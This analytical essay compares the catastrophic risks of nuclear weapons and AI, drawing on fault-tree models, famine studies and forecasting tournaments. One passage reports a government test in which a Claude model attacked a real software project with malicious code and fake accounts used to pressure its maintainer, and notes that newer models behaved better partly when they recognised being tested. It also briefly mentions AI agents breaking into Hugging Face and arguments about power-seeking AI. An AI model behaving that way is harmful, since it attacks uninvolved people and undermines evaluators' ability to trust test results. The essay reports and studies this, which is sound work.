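The same can hold for hazards. Suppose N's chance of a catastrophe lies between 2% and 6%, and A's between 1% and 5%. If the uncertainty in both comes from one source, such as how badly great-power relations will go, and A always stays one point below N, then N is the greater risk in every case. If the errors are independent, N might be at 2% while A is at 5%, or N at 6% and A at 1%, and nobody can rank them. Engineers once used a similar idea to compare reactor designs by "relative risk", although they had little confidence in the absolute figures. That is reasonable when the designs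 share most of their parts, since an error in a valve's failure rate shifts both results in the same direction.

AI and nuclear weapons share some uncertainties. Hostility between the United States and China would raise both risks, and a forecaster who exaggerates disasters in general will probably exaggerate both. But the largest unknowns are unrelated. For example, whether AI systems could resist being shut down doesn't affect how much soot a burning city would send into the upper atmosphere. So errors in the two estimates will mostly be uncorrelated, and overlapping ranges should usually prevent a ranking.

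Some people rank the risks anyway by looking only at the worst case. If N's chance of a catastrophe is between 3% and 5% and A's is between 0.5% and 8%, A ranks as riskier by its highest figure and N by its lowest. Troffaes observed that rules based on the worst or best case usually select a single option even when people know nothing, whereas maximality and interval dominance leave several options open and narrow them as knowledge improves. A worst-case rule can still be a reasonable policy for irreversible damage. But in this example it ranks A first only because A's range is wider. If research narrowed that range to between 1% and 3%, N would rank as riskier by both figures, though A itself had not changed.

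## What history and models show about each hazard

Analysts have two kinds of evidence about how likely a nuclear or AI catastrophe is: the historical record, and models that break a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. The nuclear record is long and includes one war in which the weapons were used, several crises and many false alarms. The AI record is short and contains no catastrophe, but researchers can run experiments on AI systems, which they can't do with nuclear war.

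### Eighty-one years without another nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) reject the simple estimate of one nuclear war in 72 years, or about 1.4% a year. In 1945 only one country had the bomb, and it did not have to fear nuclear retaliation, so World War II is a poor guide to later wars. The chance of nuclear war also changes with relations between nuclear states, and some experts thought it rose during the Ukraine crisis of 2013 to 2015.

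Excluding 1945, there have been 81 years without nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of going 81 years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
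| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if it gave the observed outcome less than a 5% chance. By that standard, the record rules out yearly chances above about 3.6% but not lower ones. A yearly chance of 0.1% implies about a 10% chance over a century, while 1% implies about 63%, yet the record is only about twice as likely under 0.1% as under 1%. Someone who initially thought those two figures equally plausible should now put about two-thirds of their confidence in the lower one.

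The 81 years without nuclear war may be even weaker evidence than this. Baum and colleagues pointed out that people can look back only on a history in which people survived. If any nuclear war would have killed everyone, then everyone who checks the record would find no war, whatever *p* was, and the quiet years would be no evidence at all. A real war would probably leave billions of survivors, so the effect is smaller. If a war would have left three-eighths of humanity alive, and we compare the share of people across the possible histories who would look back on a quiet record, the 81 years favour an annual probability of 0.1% over 1% by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.1. Philosophers disagree about whether to count this way, but the evidence is weak on either method.

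Near misses also provide evidence about the risk of nuclear war. Baum and colleagues listed 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including the war of 1945. In 1960 a new American radar system identified the rising moon as a Soviet missile attack. In 1979 a technician loaded a training tape of an attack into a computer in live use, and in 1980 a faulty chip led American bomber crews to prepare for take-off. The list leans towards American incidents because the United States publishes more about its mistakes than other nuclear states do.

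Historians dispute how close these incidents came. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the American navy dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, *B-59*, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account, the captain was ready to fire the torpedo and the second captain, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov had helped to calm the captain but that they were never close to launching on purpose. Experts also disagree about the incidents as a whole. Baum and colleagues contrasted a 2014 study by Patricia Lewis and others, which concluded that many had come quite close, with a 2017 study by Bruno Tertrais, which concluded that none had since 1945.

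### Models of how a nuclear war could start

Nuclear wars are too rare to count, so modellers count the events that could lead to one. In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman used this approach to estimate the risk of a nuclear war growing out of a crisis like the one over Cuba. According to Baum and colleagues, he multiplied four quantities: the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis (6%), the chance that one of them does (a third), the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the chance that this grows into full-scale war. He based the first two on history. The last two steps have never happened, so he could only assume a range of 10% to 50% for each. The product runs from about 0.02% to 0.5% a year, and the 25-fold spread comes entirely from those two assumed ranges.

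Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modeled one kind of war in more detail, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They used a fault tree, a method from nuclear power engineering. The analyst starts with the disaster and works back to the events that could cause it, multiplying their chances where several must all happen and adding their rates where any one is enough.

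Barrett and colleagues' tree follows American procedure. A warning from one type of sensor leads to a Missile Display Conference. If a second type of sensor agrees, officers call a Threat Assessment Conference, and if they have high confidence, they call a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president. From 1977 to 1983 the United States held 43 to 255 display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences each year. As far as the public record shows, it has never held a Missile Attack Conference. Barrett and colleagues knew of one comparable event in Russia, in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked like an American missile and the country's leaders considered a response. They assumed that Russian procedure resembles the American one and that false alarms still occur at about the 1977 to 1983 rate.

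A false alarm is more dangerous during a crisis, when officers expect an attack and accept weaker evidence of one. Barrett and colleagues estimated that the yearly chance of a crisis is between 0 and 6%, most likely 2%, and that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. They ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values for each uncertain input. The median result was a 0.9% chance of accidental war per year and the mean was 2%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3%.

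The weakest input is the chance that leaders launch when an alarm reaches them, because they have almost never faced one. For events like this, Barrett and colleagues began by treating every chance from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then updated on the cases in which the event did not happen. One alarm that ends without a launch leaves an average estimate of one in three, and ten would bring it down to one in twelve. Some of the model's 2% therefore reflects how rarely leaders have faced an alarm, rather than evidence that they are inclined to launch. Because of the same method, when Barrett and colleagues assumed fewer false alarms, the risk fell proportionally less than the number of alarms, since fewer alarms also meant less evidence that officers dismiss them.

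Barrett and colleagues checked their result against the 37 years after 1975, when the current warning systems and procedures came into use. At the 5% significance level, 37 years without a nuclear war rule out only annual probabilities above 8%. Their model is consistent with that record, but almost any other model would be too. They advised readers to rely on the ranges and overall trends more than on particular values.

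The model is probably more reliable for comparing precautions than for estimating the absolute risk, because an error in the chance that leaders launch would raise or lower all the estimates together and leave the ratios between them about right. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each could convince the other that it had done so, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If both countries secretly took their missiles off alert half the time, the risk would fall to 0.5%.

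The 0.9% estimate covers only two countries and one kind of mistake, so even if it is correct, it is not the chance of nuclear war. The later model by Baum and colleagues includes 14 scenarios that could involve any nuclear states, such as deliberate first strikes, wars that escalate against everyone's wishes, and nuclear terrorism that a government blames on another state. They gave no overall figure because they thought it would take considerable guesswork and would probably be badly wrong.

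### How many people a nuclear war would kill

These models estimate how likely a nuclear war is, not how many people it would kill. Death toll estimates depend mostly on famine, and a 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, described how two research teams disagree about the famine. One team, led from Rutgers University, estimated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after a war between the United States and Russia. The other, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, expected burning cities to produce less soot and spread it less widely, so it predicted milder effects.

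The Rutgers team used a climate model to estimate how much a given quantity of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth. They fed the results into crop and fishery models to estimate the loss of food, then calculated how many people each country could feed. In the largest war they simulated, 4,400 warheads put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and the world's crop calories fell by about 90% within three or four years. The explosions killed 360 million people, and another 5.3 billion had no food by the end of the second year.

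Even in the largest war the team studied, the explosions alone would kill fewer than 800 million people, the threshold for a catastrophe. With famine included, a war between India and Pakistan with 250 warheads of about the size of the Hiroshima bomb would pass that threshold, because it would leave more than 900 million people without food. So a person who doubts the famine models has good reason to think that nuclear war would rarely be a catastrophe in this sense.

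One of the two most influential assumptions is the amount of soot. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviewed the science for the US Congress and found large gaps in what researchers know about how much material in a modern city would burn, how much soot the fires would produce, and how high it would rise. Height matters because rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years. The committee also thought countries were more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them, and its scenario for a large war had 2,000 warheads. It ran no models, and it left out radioactive fallout because Congress had not asked about it.

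The other assumption concerns what people would do. The Rutgers team calculated that if countries stopped exporting food, an India–Pakistan war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot would leave 2.5 billion people without food. It also calculated that everyone would have enough to eat after the same war if people ate all the crops that now feed livestock, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world. Neither case is a forecast, and the real outcome would depend on how governments behave in a situation they have never faced. The National Academies committee found that uncertainty is greatest at the two ends of the chain, in the fires and in human behaviour, and that it accumulates from one step to the next.

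### What the AI record contains

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, but this record is much weaker evidence of safety than the 81 years without nuclear war. By the same calculation, the four years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 rule out only yearly chances of catastrophe above about 53%. Even that figure assumes that the systems of 2022 and 2026 are equally dangerous, which few people believe.

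Analysts therefore look at smaller incidents, as they do with nuclear near misses. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models. The institute reported in October that the model had submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, and that no harm resulted. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattack, so the incident is evidence about what the model would do without those safeguards, and much weaker evidence about the version that customers use.

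Investigators can repeat AI incidents, unlike nuclear ones. Nobody can return to 1962, for example, to find out how often the captain of *B-59* would have fired. The institute replayed its scenario with different details. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they were also more likely to say that they were in a test, so their better behaviour might not carry over to real use.

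The disadvantage is that nobody knows which steps lead from an AI incident to a catastrophe. A false alarm at a missile warning centre is a known number of steps from a launch, and analysts can see which step stopped it. A model that attacks a software project has gone beyond its limits, but there is no agreed list of what else would have to happen before a tenth of humanity died. Some of those steps may be impossible, or AI developers may already have passed several without noticing. Hellman multiplied the rate of crises by the chance of each later step, and doing the same for AI incidents would require such a list.

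*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, identifies further problems with incident data. Developers tend to publicise successes more than failures. Databases of software flaws usually do not record whether AI helped an attacker, even when other sources confirm that it did. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, researchers will also have more trouble finding attacks made without it, which they need as a baseline for measuring how much AI helps attackers. Nuclear data has a similar gap, because the American warning command stopped publishing its false alarm figures in the mid-1980s.

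Tests of what models can do have a different weakness. The workshop's participants agreed that a benchmark can show that a capability exists, but not how often anyone would use it or how much damage would follow. If a model can find flaws in software, the harm depends on factors outside the model, such as who wants to exploit the flaws, which targets they choose and how quickly defenders respond.

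### Early models of AI risk

The first models of AI risk used a method from nuclear risk analysis. In 2017 Barrett and Baum, who had worked on the 2013 study of accidental nuclear war, drew fault trees for a superintelligent AI system taking control. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Koessler and Schuett reviewed this work and doubted that fault trees alone could give much insight into AI catastrophes, which involve interacting political, economic and technical events.

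Jackson and colleagues gave a related reason. Engineers can list how the equipment in a nuclear power plant might fail before it does. General-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, can fail in ways that its output does not show, and gains new abilities from one version to the next. A fault tree leaves out anything its author did not think of, so it tends to be less complete for AI than for a reactor. The objection also applies to nuclear war, though less strongly. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that their model omits many ways an accidental war could begin.

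The workshop compared two newer approaches. One starts with a specific attack and estimates how often people attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage it does, first without AI and then with it. Experts supply the figures after seeing benchmark results, and in some studies language models replace some of the experts. Researchers who applied this method to cyberattacks found that AI raises the risk across the types of attack they studied. The other approach is a Bayesian network, a diagram of the causes of an outcome that gives the probability of each one depending on the others. It is meant to show when a risk crosses a threshold at which a regulator should act. But a standard network cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

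Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues considered seldom justified. Suppose an attack has five steps and AI gives an attacker a 50% chance at each one. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If the same skill decides all five, so that an attacker who manages one step manages them all, the attack succeeds 50% of the time. Checking for such links takes a lot of work, because five inputs have 10 pairs to check and ten inputs have 45.

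Jackson and colleagues treated the field as young and did not estimate the risk of any scenario, so there is no AI counterpart to the estimate of 0.9% a year for accidental nuclear war. In a real comparison, the range for nuclear war would be wide and the range for AI would be mostly guesswork. Imprecise probabilities can express this uncertainty but cannot reduce it.

### AI in nuclear warning and command

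In 2026 researchers at King's College London ran simulated international crises in which language models made the decisions, and the models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary, accepted the result but argued that it doesn't describe a likely future, because no leader, elected or authoritarian, would hand over the most important decision of their life. A US law calls for keeping a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. The commentary also cited a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. The study is weak evidence, since an army would be unlikely to advertise such a project.

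The argument about leaders is persuasive on who gives the order, but machines increasingly select the information leaders act on. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the British think tank Chatham House, worried that an AI system could be wrong when people have neither the time nor the information to challenge it. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft although human operators were in the loop. Messmer compared this danger with the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, when a new warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve more, so he did not report an attack. An AI system would have little data from which to learn what an American attack looks like, because nuclear crises are rare and each one is different.

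Messmer also described a benefit of AI, which can analyse sensor data faster and more fully than people can. If it identified real and false attacks sooner, leaders would have more time to decide. In the fault tree of Barrett and colleagues, keeping submarines away from the coast cut the risk by two-thirds solely by giving leaders more time, and faster analysis might have some of the same effect. Any gain would depend on how many extra false alarms the new system produced and how readily officers believed them.

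AI Frontiers expects AI to raise the risk of war mainly by affecting human decisions. Governments may feel less secure as they race for an advantage they cannot measure, and deepfakes and faulty analysis may mislead them in a crisis. AI may also help hypersonic missiles steer around defences and sensors, which would cut the time to decide from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. The missile example is the most concrete but also the hardest to attribute to AI, since Russia put its Avangard glide vehicle into service in 2019, before the current generation of AI systems.

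Both authors describe the direction of the effects but don't estimate their size. An analyst who wanted to count the nuclear wars that would not happen without AI as a separate category between the two hazards could describe plausible mechanisms but would have no figures for them.

### When the argument behind a number is wrong

Some calculated probabilities are extremely small, such as the chance that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why people should not take them at face value. A calculation gives the chance of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

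P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) is the chance of the disaster given that the argument is sound. A report on the risk supplies only this one term.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The case where the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion. The reader's estimate should therefore be about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

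One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cited an analysis of medical research suggesting that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every thousand papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals retract papers only for flaws that other scientists notice. To estimate the chance of failure more carefully, Ord and colleagues divided an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can be wrong. In the dispute about nuclear famine, both sides accept the same physics but disagree about the model, in particular how much soot the fires make and where it goes.

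Ord and colleagues argued that when an estimate is close to zero, a flaw in it is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than lower, because almost any alternative figure is higher. The reverse holds for figures close to 100%, so anyone who is nearly certain that AI will destroy humanity should lower their estimate for the same reason. For figures in between, the correction is usually small. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the model of accidental nuclear war is badly wrong. If the true figure in that case is 0.1% a year, the overall estimate falls from 0.9% to about 0.7%. If it is 5%, the estimate rises to about 1.7%. Both results are well inside the range that Barrett and colleagues gave.

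The formula has much more effect on claims that something almost cannot happen. *Extinction of the human species* judged that a nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction directly. Anyone who put that chance at one in a million would mostly be expressing trust in the climate models. The estimate could not be lower than the chance that the models are wrong multiplied by the chance of extinction if they are. The same limit applies when an AI company argues that its model cannot escape its control. A second, independent argument helps. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of a flaw and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

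The formula still requires a figure for the risk if the argument is wrong, which cannot be calculated. In 2020 the Cambridge researcher Simon Beard, with Thomas Rowe and James Fox, reviewed the methods researchers had used to quantify threats to humanity's survival, including individual opinion, surveys, fault trees and prediction markets. They judged each method by its rigour, how it handled uncertainty, how practical it was for researchers with few resources, and how useful it was for policy, and found no single best method. They also complained that people who study existential risk often repeat figures from poor uses of a method when better ones exist.

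Baum published a reply the same year, accepting much of the review and adding that easier methods tend to give worse results. He also questioned how often anyone needs to know the probability, since many decisions do not depend on it. Moving the submarines, for example, cuts the risk by about the same proportion whether the starting figure is 0.1% or 2%. A claim that AI is the larger risk, however, does depend on the probability. Analysts have at least begun to use the harder methods for nuclear war, but for AI catastrophe they rely mostly on the easiest one, asking well-informed people what they think.

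## What expert forecasts say when both hazards are on one scale

Published probabilities that AI will destroy humanity are rarely comparable with published probabilities of nuclear war, because they usually refer to different outcomes and different periods. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with an economist who tried to make such estimates comparable. Karger recalled that when he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock searched the literature, they found estimates of AI risk for outcomes ranging from a bad effect to human extinction. In 2022 they ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked the same people matching questions about both hazards.

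The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT's release, so its figures reflect participants' beliefs in 2022, not current estimates. They are still probably the best evidence on whether forecasters rate AI as the greater risk when they use the same definitions and dates for both hazards.

### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger and Tetlock run with Josh Rosenberg, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within two years. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or dangers to humanity in general.

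The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of people dying within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Participants estimated the chance that each hazard would cause each outcome by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. The nuclear questions asked about "incidents involving nuclear weapons", so they covered a terrorist bomb as well as a war between states. They left out reactor accidents, dirty bombs and weapons tests because the institute's experts did not think these could plausibly kill so many people.

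Participants first made their forecasts alone. Each then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, to argue and revise. The organisers next merged superforecaster teams with expert teams for another round of argument. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and could change their own one last time. Participants also answered some of 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much companies would spend on training a single AI model. Over the four months they wrote more than five million words.

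The organisers of the 2022 tournament could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the superforecasters' and experts' answers and earn more the closer they come. There is some evidence that people who do this well also make accurate short-range forecasts, but none yet for forecasts decades ahead. Participants could also win cash prizes if their teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and there are few good early indicators of distant outcomes.

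### The ranking changes with the threshold

The table shows each group's median final forecast for 2100. The AI figures come from a write-up by Rose Hadshar and the institute.

| Chance by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters on AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters on nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI experts on AI | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear experts on nuclear weapons | 8% | 0.55% |

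The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. The same forecasters' estimates therefore support Musk's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons at the higher death toll but not at the lower one.

The curves cross because the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. Dividing their probability of extinction by their probability of catastrophe gives the chance that a catastrophe, once it happens, goes on to kill almost everybody, which is about 1 in 50 for nuclear weapons and more than 1 in 6 for AI. The teams' written arguments help explain the difference. Several noted that a great-power war would mostly strike the northern hemisphere, and that nobody would aim missiles at isolated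 Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra. AI might continue to do harm after the initial catastrophe, for example by using up resources that people need to live. Other participants answered that millions of people live very remotely and that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them.

Expected deaths do not settle which hazard is riskier either. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed exactly 800 million people, the superforecasters' medians would imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI and 37 million from nuclear weapons. If such catastrophes killed more than about 1.1 billion people on average, whichever hazard caused them, expected deaths would be higher for nuclear weapons. In the Rutgers famine models, a war between the United States and Russia kills far more people than that. The calculation is rough, because medians from separate questions may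 not be consistent with each other.

Which hazard ranks as the greater risk also depends on the date. The next table shows the chance for AI divided by the chance for nuclear weapons, so a figure above 1 means AI is the greater risk.

| AI risk ÷ nuclear risk | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe, experts | 0.35 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
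| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.1 | 3 | 5 |
| Extinction, experts | 1 | 9 | 5.5 |

For 2030, neither group rated AI as more likely than nuclear weapons to cause catastrophe or extinction. For 2050 and 2100, both groups rated AI as more likely to cause extinction, but only the experts rated it as more likely to cause catastrophe.

The expert rows need more caution than the superforecaster rows, because the same 88 superforecasters answered both sets of questions, while the expert figures combine about 30 AI experts judging AI with 13 nuclear experts judging nuclear weapons. Specialising in a subject may make people worry more about it, or people who worry about a subject may be more likely to specialise in it. The nuclear experts put the risk of nuclear extinction at 0.55%, while experts from other fields put it at 0.19%. Experts and superforecasters both put the extinction risk from AI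 at about five times the risk from nuclear weapons, but this agreement may be partly a coincidence, since the two groups' estimates differ about eightfold for AI and sevenfold for nuclear weapons.

Much of the disagreement about nuclear weapons was about famine. Experts' estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their estimate of the chance of nuclear extinction was more than seven times as high. The institute suggested that the groups differed more over nuclear winter than over the chance of war. Forecasters also disagreed about how to use the historical record. Some counted the bombings of 1945 as one or two events in 77 years, while others started from zero because neither bombing killed a tenth of humanity. One team wrote that such choices changed the answer by a factor of ten or more.

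### Ord's estimates and the surveys of AI researchers

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known earlier comparison in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Hadshar wrote that Ord and the superforecasters agreed on how the risks compare, but in her table the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is 100 for Ord and about 5 for the superforecasters.

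Ord's nuclear figure, 0.1%, falls between the superforecasters' 0.074% and the nuclear experts' 0.55%. So nearly all of the difference between Ord and the superforecasters comes from AI, where his figure is 26 times theirs. His definition explains some of that gap, because an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. People often miss this distinction when they repeat his figures. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), for example, describes them as probabilities of human extinction. Ord's figures are also one person's judgment, and Karger noted that people cite them widely although Ord is not a specialist in each of the fields involved.

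An older survey shows the same reversal as the tournament. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks to estimate risks up to 2100. The median estimates were 10% that nuclear wars would kill at least a billion people and 5% that superintelligent AI would. For extinction, they were 1% for nuclear wars and 5% for AI. The respondents were few and wrote their answers quickly, but the reversal predates modern AI.

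Surveys of AI researchers are much larger but contain no nuclear question, so they cannot be used to rank the two hazards. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* quotes a survey of 738 researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The 5% figure also has no deadline, so a respondent could be thinking of the next fifty years or the next thousand.

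Researchers' knowledge of the arguments varies too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or equally because worried people read more about safety, so the finding is weak evidence that the worried are right.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, instead calculated a figure from an explicit argument. He split it into premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones held. He gave 65% that people could build AI capable of planning and acting strategically at an affordable cost, and 80% that they would have strong incentives to do so. He gave 40% that systems that do not seek power would be much harder to build than ones that do but still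 look attractive, and 65% that some of the power-seeking systems would do over a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 14% that all four hold. Hadshar lists this number beside the tournament's catastrophe forecasts, although a trillion dollars of damage might kill nobody. Two further premises brought Carlsmith's estimate of existential catastrophe down to 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%.

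### How far to trust the tournament's figures

People chose whether to take part, which may have skewed the forecasts. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers of the full results pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as one of the world's most important problems, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who remained may therefore have been more worried than their colleagues. Karger suggested they could also have been less worried, since the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong, so that group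 may have lost some of its most sceptical members.

Four months of argument changed few minds. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Some of the debate was poor. Karger described an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion. Participants later complained about having to argue in written threads and sometimes waiting more than a week for a reply.

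Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggested a less flattering explanation. People who share evidence and weigh it carefully should move closer together, but people who look for evidence that confirms their views may not, especially when the question is so distant that nobody will ever prove them wrong. In line with this, the participants who argued most strongly that AI was dangerous gave extreme forecasts for the far future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

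In a 2023 follow-up, the institute looked more closely for the source of the disagreement by bringing together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1%, and the concerned group's was about 25%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and understood each other's arguments well, according to Karger, but barely changed their estimates. The answer to the best short-range question they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point by 2030.

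Both sides nevertheless gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and included AI disasters that killed at least half of humanity, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about when AI would become dangerous, and how AI ranks against nuclear weapons depends heavily on that timing.

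Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons, which suggests that each estimate partly reflects a general view of how fragile the world is. This affects comparisons less than the separate estimates, because if a pessimistic person doubles every estimate, the ratio between AI and nuclear weapons stays the same. But the correlation is not perfect, and the two groups gave similar estimates only for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, which have the longest record. Both groups put the extinction risk from these at about 0.004%.

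Reciprocal scoring gives a reason to lower the AI figures. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the median for AI extinction was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If people who predict others well also predict the world well, these lower estimates deserve more weight. However, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community that has often discussed forecasts together. The best scorers also gave lower estimates for every other danger, so this does not clearly change the ratio of AI to nuclear risk.

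### Odds and percentages

The institute also surveyed several hundred college graduates, whose answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then gave the same people a list of unlikely events with known odds, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, which is a drop by a factor of 600,000 for AI.

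The new question changed both the format and the examples, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. People who think in percentages may find it hard to express a risk much smaller than 1%, or the examples may have pulled them towards tiny numbers. When the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, several participants chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that extinction is very unlikely. People also use the same words for very different numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist when a journalist asked about the chance that AI would cause extinction, and then put it at about 15%.

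When Karger described these results in 2024, the institute had not tried the odds question on its experts or superforecasters. One of its employees guessed that the effect would be smaller for them, because experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect could cut their figures a thousandfold. Such a cut would matter a great deal in a cost-benefit analysis, but less for ranking the hazards if the figures for both fell together. The public sample gives a little support for the idea that they would. The medians for AI and for all causes were both much lower in the odds version, but AI's was 50% of the all-cause median there, compared with 40% in the percentage version.

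### What had happened by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, which is a reason to prefer the tournament's medians to any one person's forecast.

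Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. Across this result and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

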